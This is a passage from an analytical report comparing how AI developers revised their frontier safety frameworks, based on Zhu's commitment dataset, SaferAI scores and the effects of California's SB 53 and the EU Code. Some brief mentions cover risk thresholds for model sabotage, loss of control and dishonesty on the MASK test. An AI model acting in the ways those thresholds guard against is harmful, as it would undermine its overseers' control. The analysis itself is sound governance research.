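One company's history and one employee's memory are not enough to establish whether other developers over-pledged too. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, twelve pairs in all, and built a dataset of 710 commitments. Zhu traced each commitment from the earlier version to the later one and judged whether it had become stronger or weaker, stayed the same, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it affected what the developer would test, how firmly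 the developer promised to act, or what would happen if a test went badly.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The table shows how this varied. Its last column counts new commitments, which are not included in the 75%.

| Framework | Existing commitments changed | Share weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
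| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 |
| Microsoft, first to second | 13 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver, first to second | 15 | 73% | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions | 66 | 65% | 22 |

Developers that had promised much less than they intended would have had little reason to weaken so many commitments. WTO members with high tariff ceilings mostly leave them alone, and China and India have replaced easy climate targets with somewhat higher ones. Some of the commitments that developers weakened were central. Meta, for example, had promised not to release a model it had rated high risk in testing, and now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

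The figure depends on how Zhu counted. Zhu recorded a commitment as weakened if the developer strengthened one part of it and weakened another, and excluding these mixed cases lowers the share to 70%. If the 173 new commitments count as improvements, only 48% of all material changes were in the weaker direction. Many commitments did not change at all. Developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions.

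In the simple model, the penalty for retreating is calculated from the chance of falling short, so it depends on these choices about what to count. A 75% chance would imply a penalty of about 1.3, low enough for over-pledging, while a 43% chance would imply about 2.3, just high enough for under-pledging. Neither figure is a real estimate, because the commitments in a policy are not independent bets.

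The coding also has limits. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Further runs with Claude models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models put the weakened share at 77% and 78%, against 85% in the final coding. No person other than Zhu coded the documents independently, so the checks show that the method is consistent but are weaker evidence that it is accurate.

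A larger difficulty is that readers cannot tell from a weaker text what the developer does. When Anthropic doubled its testing interval, it may have abandoned a promise that it was struggling to keep, or it may have improved its testing. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve, but it could still hold the discussion twice a year. If it does, the revision created overhang where there had been none. The same edit can therefore be a retreat from an over-pledge or the start of under-pledging, and telling which would require data on what the company did before and after the edit.

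Zhu also examined whether readers could learn about the changes from the developers' announcements. For 64% of material changes, the announcement did not identify both the commitment that had changed and the direction of the change. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments but only 52% of strengthened ones. If a general mention of the topic counts as disclosure, the announcements left out 30% of all changes, and the gap between weakened and strengthened commitments almost disappeared. Zhu does not claim that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write announcements may be more interested in what is new.

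A company faces few consequences for weakening a commitment when nobody notices, as happened with companies that quietly dropped their emissions targets. Anthropic explained its main change at length, which was to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. But readers could not have learned from its announcement about 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

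### Vague frameworks after the Seoul summit

Most developers published their first framework after May 2024, when companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write one. Six of those companies, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, over-pledged and still had no framework when *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* appeared. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

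Low scores alone don't show that companies were holding back. The researchers gave less credit for "may" than for "will", and assessed only the text of each framework, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Their standard was also demanding, since nobody has decades of experience managing the risks of frontier AI. But the pattern of scores helps distinguish between reasons for vagueness.

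We would expect a company that wants to keep its options open to be vaguest about the decisions that could hurt it most, and many companies are. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but eight scored 25% or less for promising to stop if safeguards proved inadequate. xAI, for example, says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

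Low effort seems a likelier explanation than hedging for why so many companies left out promises that would be easy to keep. Nine scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Seven said nothing useful about internal audits. Microsoft and Amazon have long-established systems of corporate oversight, yet they scored only 25% and 21% for describing how they govern AI risk. The companies could have described practices they already had or copied a competitor's. A framework that combined the best answer to each question would have scored 54%.

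In other areas, nobody seems to know what to promise. The best answers combined would have scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. Measures against losing control of an AI system had a median score of 6%, and the leading developers mostly described planned research. Some of this vagueness probably comes from honest uncertainty, which Tørstad and Wiborg also describe in climate pledges.

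Low ambition is easier to recognise when a company states it clearly. Cohere says its framework does not cover the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it considers the research on these dangers immature. One may disagree with that, but the commitment is modest and precisely stated, and it leaves no slack.

Smaller developers sometimes promised more than the leaders. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five at the frontier scored best. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework. The researchers suggest that such companies face less pressure to act on what they write. A company that does not expect to build a dangerous model soon can make strict promises about one without giving up much.

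xAI over-pledged despite its vague wording. It promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report. Its draft framework had also set numerical limits for some capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking. The company removed the limits from the final version in August. It also dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and said instead that it might show outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

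The best test for slack would be to compare what companies write with what they do, but only rough measures exist. SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind may be doing more than its framework requires, while Meta's framework may make its practice look better than it is. This is only weak evidence, because the two projects used different criteria and neither had access to internal plans that would show what each company intended when it wrote its framework.

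## AI safety frameworks that can be enforced against their authors

Until 2026, a developer that fell short of its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. California and the European Union (EU) have now attached legal duties to these documents, so developers that must follow their frameworks have a new reason to promise less.

### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that such a company must write and publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework,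 it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The amount depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Lawmakers also narrowed a ban on false or misleading statements to exclude those that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

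The EU's rules come from its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding and carries fines. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

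Neither set of rules forbids a company from weakening its framework. In California, a developer may lower a safeguard first and explain the change up to 30 days later. The EU Code is somewhat stricter, because signatories must keep their frameworks up to the state of the art and judge whether each model's risks are acceptable. They can still drop a promise that goes beyond that standard.

Under SB 53, a company therefore risks more by breaking a promise than by withdrawing it, whereas the simple model of pledging treated the two alike. A breach can lead to a penalty, while a withdrawal requires a published explanation. A company that sees a breach coming can change its text in time, so the promises that carry the most legal risk are those it might break before it notices, such as a testing deadline or a security rule that every employee has to follow.

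### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. It said that this framework would serve as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulation, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The policy would describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

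In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it openly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, so the duty to justify changes to a legal framework does not appear to have applied. A company with two documents can decide which of its promises the attorney general may enforce. Promises in the voluntary document still carry some legal risk, since a regulator might treat a false one as deception, as the Federal Trade Commission does with privacy policies.

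If Anthropic had written its compliance framework mainly to limit its liability, we would expect it to promise less there than in its voluntary policy. It does promise less on some points, but on others it promises as much or more.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage, and loss of control, and in March 2026 Anthropic added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The July 2026 version of the voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation.

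The enforceable text on security testing is much less detailed than the voluntary text it replaced. Until February 2026, the voluntary policy called for independent validation of Anthropic's risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and periodic tests by reputable outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped these commitments. The closest remaining equivalent Zhu found is in the compliance framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", a statement that would be hard to break. Anthropic's account of the revision did not tell readers to look for the commitments in another document.

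The two documents also differ on how quickly Anthropic must disclose a change. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and records the differences. Under the compliance framework, it has 30 days after a material update to publish a changelog with justifications. Zhu notes that the 30-day provision follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly, except that the law does not require a changelog. Anthropic keeps every version of the voluntary policy online, but Zhu could find only the latest of the compliance framework's four versions, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of its changes to that document against the earlier texts.

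There is no sign that Anthropic set looser danger thresholds in its legally enforceable compliance framework than in its voluntary policy. It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May 2026 and in the compliance framework on 8 June. It changed the threshold for automated research in the voluntary policy on 8 July and in the compliance framework on 24 July. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the two documents consistent if it wanted the legal one to serve as a low, fixed minimum. It also revised the compliance framework three times in just over seven months, which suggests that the law makes revisions only slightly harder.

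### The missing halt clause at OpenAI

OpenAI also keeps two documents. It designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
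|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
| Model reaches the top hacking threshold | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless further measures make the risk acceptable |
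| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and testing is available and feasible | OpenAI may seek outside input |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, under conditions | No provision |

The law seems to have widened what OpenAI covers. The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion follow California's definition of catastrophic risk and include much smaller disasters than the voluntary framework does. Coverage of manipulation is still thin. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release.

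The third row shows the strongest sign of cautious drafting. OpenAI describes the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words in both documents. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI attaches an instruction to halt development. The legal framework includes the threshold but not the instruction. It says OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI might otherwise refuse approval, but it never commits the company to stop.

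OpenAI evidently knew how to describe the danger, so uncertainty about the technology does not explain the omission. Fear of liability would explain it, but a simpler explanation is that the legal framework is written to satisfy the law, which does not require a halt clause, and OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices. The last row of the table also fits poorly with a purely defensive motive, because a company seeking legal flexibility would have wanted to keep the clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does. However, OpenAI may have thought that its broad language about acceptable risk already gave it enough flexibility.

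### Promises cut back to the legal minimum

Microsoft gave the law as its reason for promising less. In February 2026 it moved its framework discussions from every six months to every twelve, and in its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, it described this as adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review, which the old schedule already satisfied, so neither forced the change. But a company that can be penalized for missing its own deadline gains no legal benefit from setting one earlier than the law requires. The commitment is minor and Microsoft may have had administrative reasons too, but no other developer has linked a weaker promise to the new rules so directly.

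xAI made a commitment vaguer. In December 2025 its framework said that it would accept a model for release only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models lie. In June 2026 the company replaced this with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The old limit was lenient, but anyone with the test results could tell whether a model had met it. Nobody outside the company can do that with the new criteria.

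The June revision also shows the limits of requiring developers to explain changes. According to Zhu's data, xAI changed 34 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 24 of them. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of the revision. If SB 53 applied, the company should have published a justification within 30 days of any material change. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and points out that the statute does not define "material modification". A developer could argue that many small changes to individual commitments did not materially change its framework.

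### Before and after January 2026

If the new rules made developers more careful about retreating, we would expect developers to weaken fewer commitments after the rules took effect. Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026 and found that the share of changes that weakened commitments fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. The table adds figures calculated from Zhu's counts.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
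|---|---|---|
| Revisions compared | 6 | 6 |
| Existing commitments changed | 144 | 162 |
| Share weakened, removed or relocated | 78% | 72% |
| Same share without Anthropic | 76% | 60% |
| New commitments | 52 | 121 |

The fall does not show that the law worked. The two columns cover different sets of companies, with OpenAI only in the first and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the second. xAI made half of the earlier revisions. Leaving out Anthropic increases the fall from 6 percentage points to 16. Commitments within a revision also tend to change together, so 306 changes from a dozen revisions provide much less information than 306 independent changes would.

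The law's effective date is also a poor dividing line. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so a company could have adjusted its framework before the law took effect. Anthropic's large revision of February 2026 falls in the second column, but it changed the company's voluntary policy, not the document it wrote to comply with the law.

The rules could also have opposing effects. A company that finds it harder to retreat should weaken fewer promises afterwards, but it also has a reason to drop risky promises when the rules arrive. These effects could cancel out, leaving the average much the same. To separate them, researchers would need similar developers that the rules do not cover, and few companies build such models.

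Meta's revision accounts for 57 of the 121 new commitments, so the rise in new commitments is less impressive than it looks beside the fall in weakened ones. Legal duties may have prompted some of these additions, because a company that has to describe how it handles a subject will write more about it. Developers did not describe their changes more fully after the law took effect. Their announcements failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before January 2026 and 67% afterwards.

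### External review: a promise below the plan

The clearest case of overhang is the external review of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's policy describes a demanding external review but requires it only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves so much out of its public version that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. An outside organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic receives an almost complete version of the report. It assesses the reasoning, says where it disagrees and judges whether Anthropic was right to withhold material from the public. Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days.

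Anthropic planned to do much more than this. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was aiming for regular external review as soon as possible and was already working on a review of its current report. He gives several reasons for not promising it yet. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer criticised it unreasonably. Its only experience with external review was a partial trial covering one of four kinds of threat. Suitable reviewers were also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and might donate to the organisations best qualified to do the work.

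Karnofsky concludes that by committing late, Anthropic was less likely to regret the commitment for lack of a suitable reviewer. This is under-pledging in the strict sense. It is also better evidence than his remark about how he would have designed the 2023 policy, because here he was describing a current decision and published his explanation on the day the new policy took effect. The motive he describes is insurance, since Anthropic did not know whether it could find a reviewer and expected to be worse off if it promised a review and then failed to deliver one.

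Karnofsky also wanted a firm commitment for later because he thought it would push Anthropic to gain experience now and show potential reviewers that there would be demand for their work. Not all of the slack was deliberate, though. He says the threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower, and that it ended up where it did partly because the staff ran out of time to refine it.

Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened the commitment. In April 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to request an external review at any time and to approve the reviewers. In July it clarified the threshold in a way that could delay a compulsory review. The threshold now is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

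### Other cases of doing more than the policy requires

Anthropic has sometimes raised a promise to match what it was already doing. In July 2026 it began requiring itself to disclose, at a high level, whenever it removes material from the public version of a risk report, and noted that its previous report already met this standard. A government does the same when it lowers a tariff ceiling to the rate it already charges. The change requires little new effort, but it stops the company from quietly dropping the practice.

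In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. Its policy required such a report only for models above a certain research threshold, and the company had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy updates that the threshold had become difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. When it released the previous model, it had therefore promised to write these reports for all clearly more capable ones. The Opus 4.6 report kept that promise, though it would look like overhang to someone who had read only the policy.

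In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, going beyond what the company's voluntary policy required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April. The current version has no threshold for hacking, and its changelog does not record the removal of one since version 3.1. Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development or take other measures the policy does not require.

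The compliance framework complicates this example because it covers cyberattacks and sorts them into risk tiers. Its enforceable rules may have required the restriction. Even if they did not, the gap would not prove that Anthropic had planned to do more than it promised, because Anthropic may not have expected a model with these abilities so soon.

Outside evaluators began working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, although neither company's framework promises this arrangement. Anthropic's July policy commits it to external review under the conditions described above, and to commissioning an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Both of OpenAI's frameworks leave outside testing largely to the company's discretion. Either company could end the arrangement without breaking its framework, although it might break an agreement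 with the evaluators. The companies wrote these documents several months or more before the evaluators arrived, so the gap between what they promised and what they did may reflect a later change of plan.

### Practice below the text

Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance after the first year of its policy and reported several cases in which it had done less than it promised. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to give warning well before a model acquired a dangerous ability.

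Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility, and when it lengthened the testing interval it also dropped the specific safety margin. If a law like SB 53 had been in force, a three-day delay could have counted as a violation. The failure was easy to see because the promise was exact, so a company that fears penalties has a reason to avoid exact promises even when it expects to come very close to keeping them.

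Anthropic met some of its public safety goals quickly but may not meet another. It does not treat these goals as firm commitments. It published them in February 2026 and had met two by 2 April, when it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Because this took less than six weeks, the work was probably well advanced when the company set the goals. In a later change log, Anthropic (2026) says it has become sceptical that isolated computer networks are feasible within the next one to two years, though it still plans to complete the first phase of that work.

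OpenAI's response to its Astra model is harder to judge. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical threshold for hacking. Under its voluntary framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. It tightened its security controls and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, but it did not halt development altogether.

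On a literal reading, OpenAI kept its promise and did more than it had to. The instruction applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that its model had done so. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, the framework calls for additional safeguards during development, which is roughly what the company introduced.

But OpenAI's legal framework weakens that defence, because the company writes there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it had applied the same caution to Astra, it would have had to stop until it had specified safeguards suited to that level of danger. OpenAI might reply that the new controls were those safeguards. It listed the controls in its announcement but did not say whether they meet the standard the framework calls for, so outsiders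 cannot tell whether the company fell short. California's attorney general would have trouble using the halt clause in any case, because OpenAI left it out of the framework it wrote for SB 53.

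## What the cases share and whether they predict slack AI frameworks

AI developers have promised too much on some points and too little on others, much as governments have on climate. The table compares AI frameworks with the other cases.

| Case | Cost of retreat | Uncertainty about future practice | Who sets the bound level | What a bigger pledge earns | Can outsiders see practice? | Direction of the gap |
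|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff ceilings | High: compensation or retaliation | High | Government, after bargaining | Concessions from others, though loose ceilings also earned credit | Yes | Large overhang in many developing countries, almost none in the largest importers |
| Climate pledges | Low to moderate: criticism, occasionally a court order | High | Government alone | Praise and perhaps finance | Mostly, after a delay | Both, with over-pledging larger worldwide |
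| Laboratory games with a never-lower rule | Retreat impossible | High about other players | Each player | Gains shared by the whole group | Yes | Low opening contributions, usually with no separate promise to compare |
| Company emissions targets | None that researchers could detect | Moderate | Company alone | Publicity for having a target | Partly | Unclear, because many outcomes are missing |
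| Privacy policies | Moderate for data already collected | High | Company alone | Some extra users | Rarely | Unknown, with guarded wording |
| AI frameworks, 2023–25 | Low, but higher than Anthropic expected | Very high | Developer alone | Trust from staff and outsiders | Rarely | Mostly over-pledging |
| AI frameworks since January 2026 | Penalties for breaching a legal framework, an explanation for weakening it | Very high | Developer, within broad legal duties | Little beyond compliance | Rarely | Mixed, with one clear case of under-pledging |

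Making a promise hard to take back does not produce slack by itself, as the tight American tariff ceilings show. Slack also appears in promises that are easy to take back, as it did in Russia's and Ukraine's Kyoto allowances.

AI frameworks differ from tariff ceilings in that a developer writes its own text without bargaining, and outsiders can rarely check what it does. Outsiders may therefore miss a broken promise, which makes over-pledging safer. They may also fail to notice when a developer does more than it promised, so nobody presses it to commit to the better practice.

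### The argument for expecting slack

The case for expecting slack in AI frameworks rests on four premises:

1. Developers expect weakening a framework to be costly.
2. They are unsure what they will later be able or willing to do.
3. A modest framework earns most of the credit that a demanding one would.
4. Raising a framework later is cheap.

If all four premises are true, we should expect a developer to promise less in its first framework than it intends to do. The next table shows whether each one holds for 2023, for current law, and for a strict one-way rule that forbids any weakening.

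| Premise | In 2023 | Under current law | Under a strict one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening is costly | Mostly false | True of a breach, much less true of an open revision | True if someone enforces the rule |
| Future practice is uncertain | True | True | True |
| A modest framework earns most of the credit | Doubtful for Anthropic | Mostly true in California, less so in the EU | Unclear |
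| Raising it later is cheap | True | Mostly true | True of the paperwork, but the increase is permanent |

Before the new laws, companies could abandon voluntary promises without much penalty. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the pledge in 2025. That year the policy analyst Peter Wildeford wrote in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies could withdraw from such commitments at any time with minimal immediate repercussions.

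Anthropic found its policy harder to revise. Karnofsky, who spent a year pushing for the new policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time "doesn't seem remotely accurate". The company also lost some trust over the change, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz spent half of his two-part response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on whether the company had broken its promises. But Anthropic's staff and followers had read its policy closely. xAI, by contrast, weakened much of its framework in June 2026 without announcing the change.

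Even a one-way rule deters weakening only if someone enforces it. Under the Paris Agreement, each climate pledge is supposed to go beyond the last, but Alt and colleagues note that more than half of the pledges governments had updated by late 2021 did not.

Developers' uncertainty is easier to establish. Karnofsky cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that nobody can currently secure an AI model against the best-resourced governments. In the simple model, however, uncertainty leads to slack only when promises are hard to take back.

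The early frameworks also made large promises look easy to keep, because developers promised certain safeguards only if a model gained a dangerous ability. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky argued that such promises could appeal to people who disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive. Those who thought it was far off might expect the promise to involve little more than running tests. A developer who agreed could accept demanding conditions because it did not expect to face them for years.

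The credit a modest framework earns depends on its audience. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had made career decisions partly because of Anthropic's commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples. If the commenter is right, the commitment helped Anthropic recruit people whom a vaguer one might not have attracted. Most other companies wrote their frameworks after promising at the Seoul summit to publish one, and could claim to have kept that promise even if the document was thin.

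California's law also does little to reward ambitious frameworks, since modest ones can satisfy it equally well. It does not forbid releasing dangerous models, prescribe a method for assessing risk or require independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). The EU Code is somewhat more demanding.

A strict one-way rule could increase the reward for a demanding framework, because customers and governments have more reason to value a promise that a developer cannot withdraw.

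The procedure for raising a commitment can be simple. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's oversight trust. No outsider has to agree. Under a one-way rule the procedure could stay simple, but the developer could never undo the increase, so it would have a reason to wait until it was sure.

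The argument failed in 2023 mainly because developers expected few consequences for weakening their promises. They over-pledged, as the simple model predicts. Current law supports a narrower prediction, that developers will leave slack in promises they might break by accident but not in those they can openly withdraw before breaking them. Microsoft's longer interval between reviews fits this prediction. Anthropic's cautious promise of external review fits the general argument but not the legal one, because the promise is in its voluntary policy.

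Companies that write their first framework after January 2026 will provide a better test of the prediction, since they have no earlier promises to defend. The prediction is strongest for a strict one-way rule, but there is no evidence about that case because nobody has tried such a rule on AI developers.

### Rewards for ambition and slack in the wording

Ambitious pledges may benefit those who make them more than the argument assumes. According to Tørstad and Wiborg, a bold climate pledge may encourage other states to follow, improve the government's reputation, and win approval from voters or campaigners. An AI developer might likewise hope that a bold pledge would help it recruit worried researchers, win cautious customers or influence the law.

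One of Karnofsky's original aims was for governments that wanted to reduce AI risk to treat companies' voluntary policies as a minimum for regulation. He now thinks it is much easier for governments to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet, because the officials he has observed care a great deal about feasibility. If so, a developer that wants strict regulation gains more by demonstrating a safeguard than by promising one.

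Courts could also give developers a reason for caution. Wildeford points out that a court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. A safeguard that most developers adopt could therefore become the standard of care for all of them, including those that never promised it.

The argument has a deeper problem, because frameworks consist mostly of words and slack can be in the wording instead of in a lower threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework defined dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but let the company decide which safeguards each level called for. If a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could keep this promise by testing more instead of pausing, even though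 a reader could take it as a promise to pause.

If it became harder to back out of commitments, a developer would probably rather loosen their wording than lower a threshold, because it would keep much of the credit for an ambitious framework. Anyone who compared only the thresholds would then find no slack. Anthropic's legal framework comes close to this, with up-to-date thresholds and a vague promise about security testing.

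Companies can also stay silent. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that California's ban on false or misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk. Another replied that the law probably also forces them to publish fairly detailed information, so a penalty for false statements made in bad faith should do more good than harm. The reply is convincing for frameworks and official reports, but less so for interviews and blog posts, where a company can say nothing.

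### What a good compliance record can hide

Suppose a watchdog checks every commitment in a developer's framework and finds that the developer kept 95% of them. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the developer promised. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even without the threat of punishment. These scholars concluded that penalties matter little and that most breaches come from unclear terms, limited capacity or unexpected events. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but doubted the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign.

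They illustrate the problem with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

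A treaty's depth is the equivalent of difficulty in music. Downs and colleagues define it as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation would stop either from cheating on an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can prevent cheating only on cuts of up to about 37%.

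Several well-kept treaties were shallow. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let their arsenals grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time and had the most compliance problems. The battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced.

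Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look like exceptions, because they cut weapons deeply without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues are unsure how deep the treaties really were, since the Soviet system that had built many of the weapons was collapsing.

The same problem affects scores for AI frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It also described much of its compliance framework as an evolution of what it had done for years. We would therefore expect Anthropic to comply with most of the law even without penalties, so a high score would not show that the law had changed its behaviour.

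Adherence scores can also penalise precise promises. A strict scorer would mark Anthropic down for its three-day delay in testing, but a developer that promised only "regular" testing could be three months late and still pass. Some developers may also score well because nobody has found their breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

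A better assessment would report the depth of each commitment as well as adherence to it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines for a treaty, the situation when states signed it and the trend before that. An assessor could similarly check what a developer was already doing when it published each commitment. This works for security controls and testing schedules, but not for safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, because there is no existing practice to compare them with.

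Downs and colleagues conclude that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement, while the simple model predicts that a party facing a higher penalty will promise less. They differ because the threat of retaliation in a trade agreement also restrains a country's partners. The country gains from their restraint, and it can promise more because they are less likely to cheat. SB 53 holds each developer to a text it wrote alone, so a demanding promise exposes the developer to penalties without assuring it about its rivals' behavior.

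### Remedies and how they could fail

A common binding minimum would give developers some of that assurance, and it worked well in the laboratory. But AI developers would be harder to bind than the players, who were identical, because developers differ in wealth, closeness to the frontier and concern about the risks. The least willing could hold the minimum down. Alt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which minimums worked particularly well if they covered everyone, not only volunteers, and if participants shared the costs in a way that allowed for their differences. An agreement among a few willing companies would cover only volunteers, and a national law would not bind every foreign rival.

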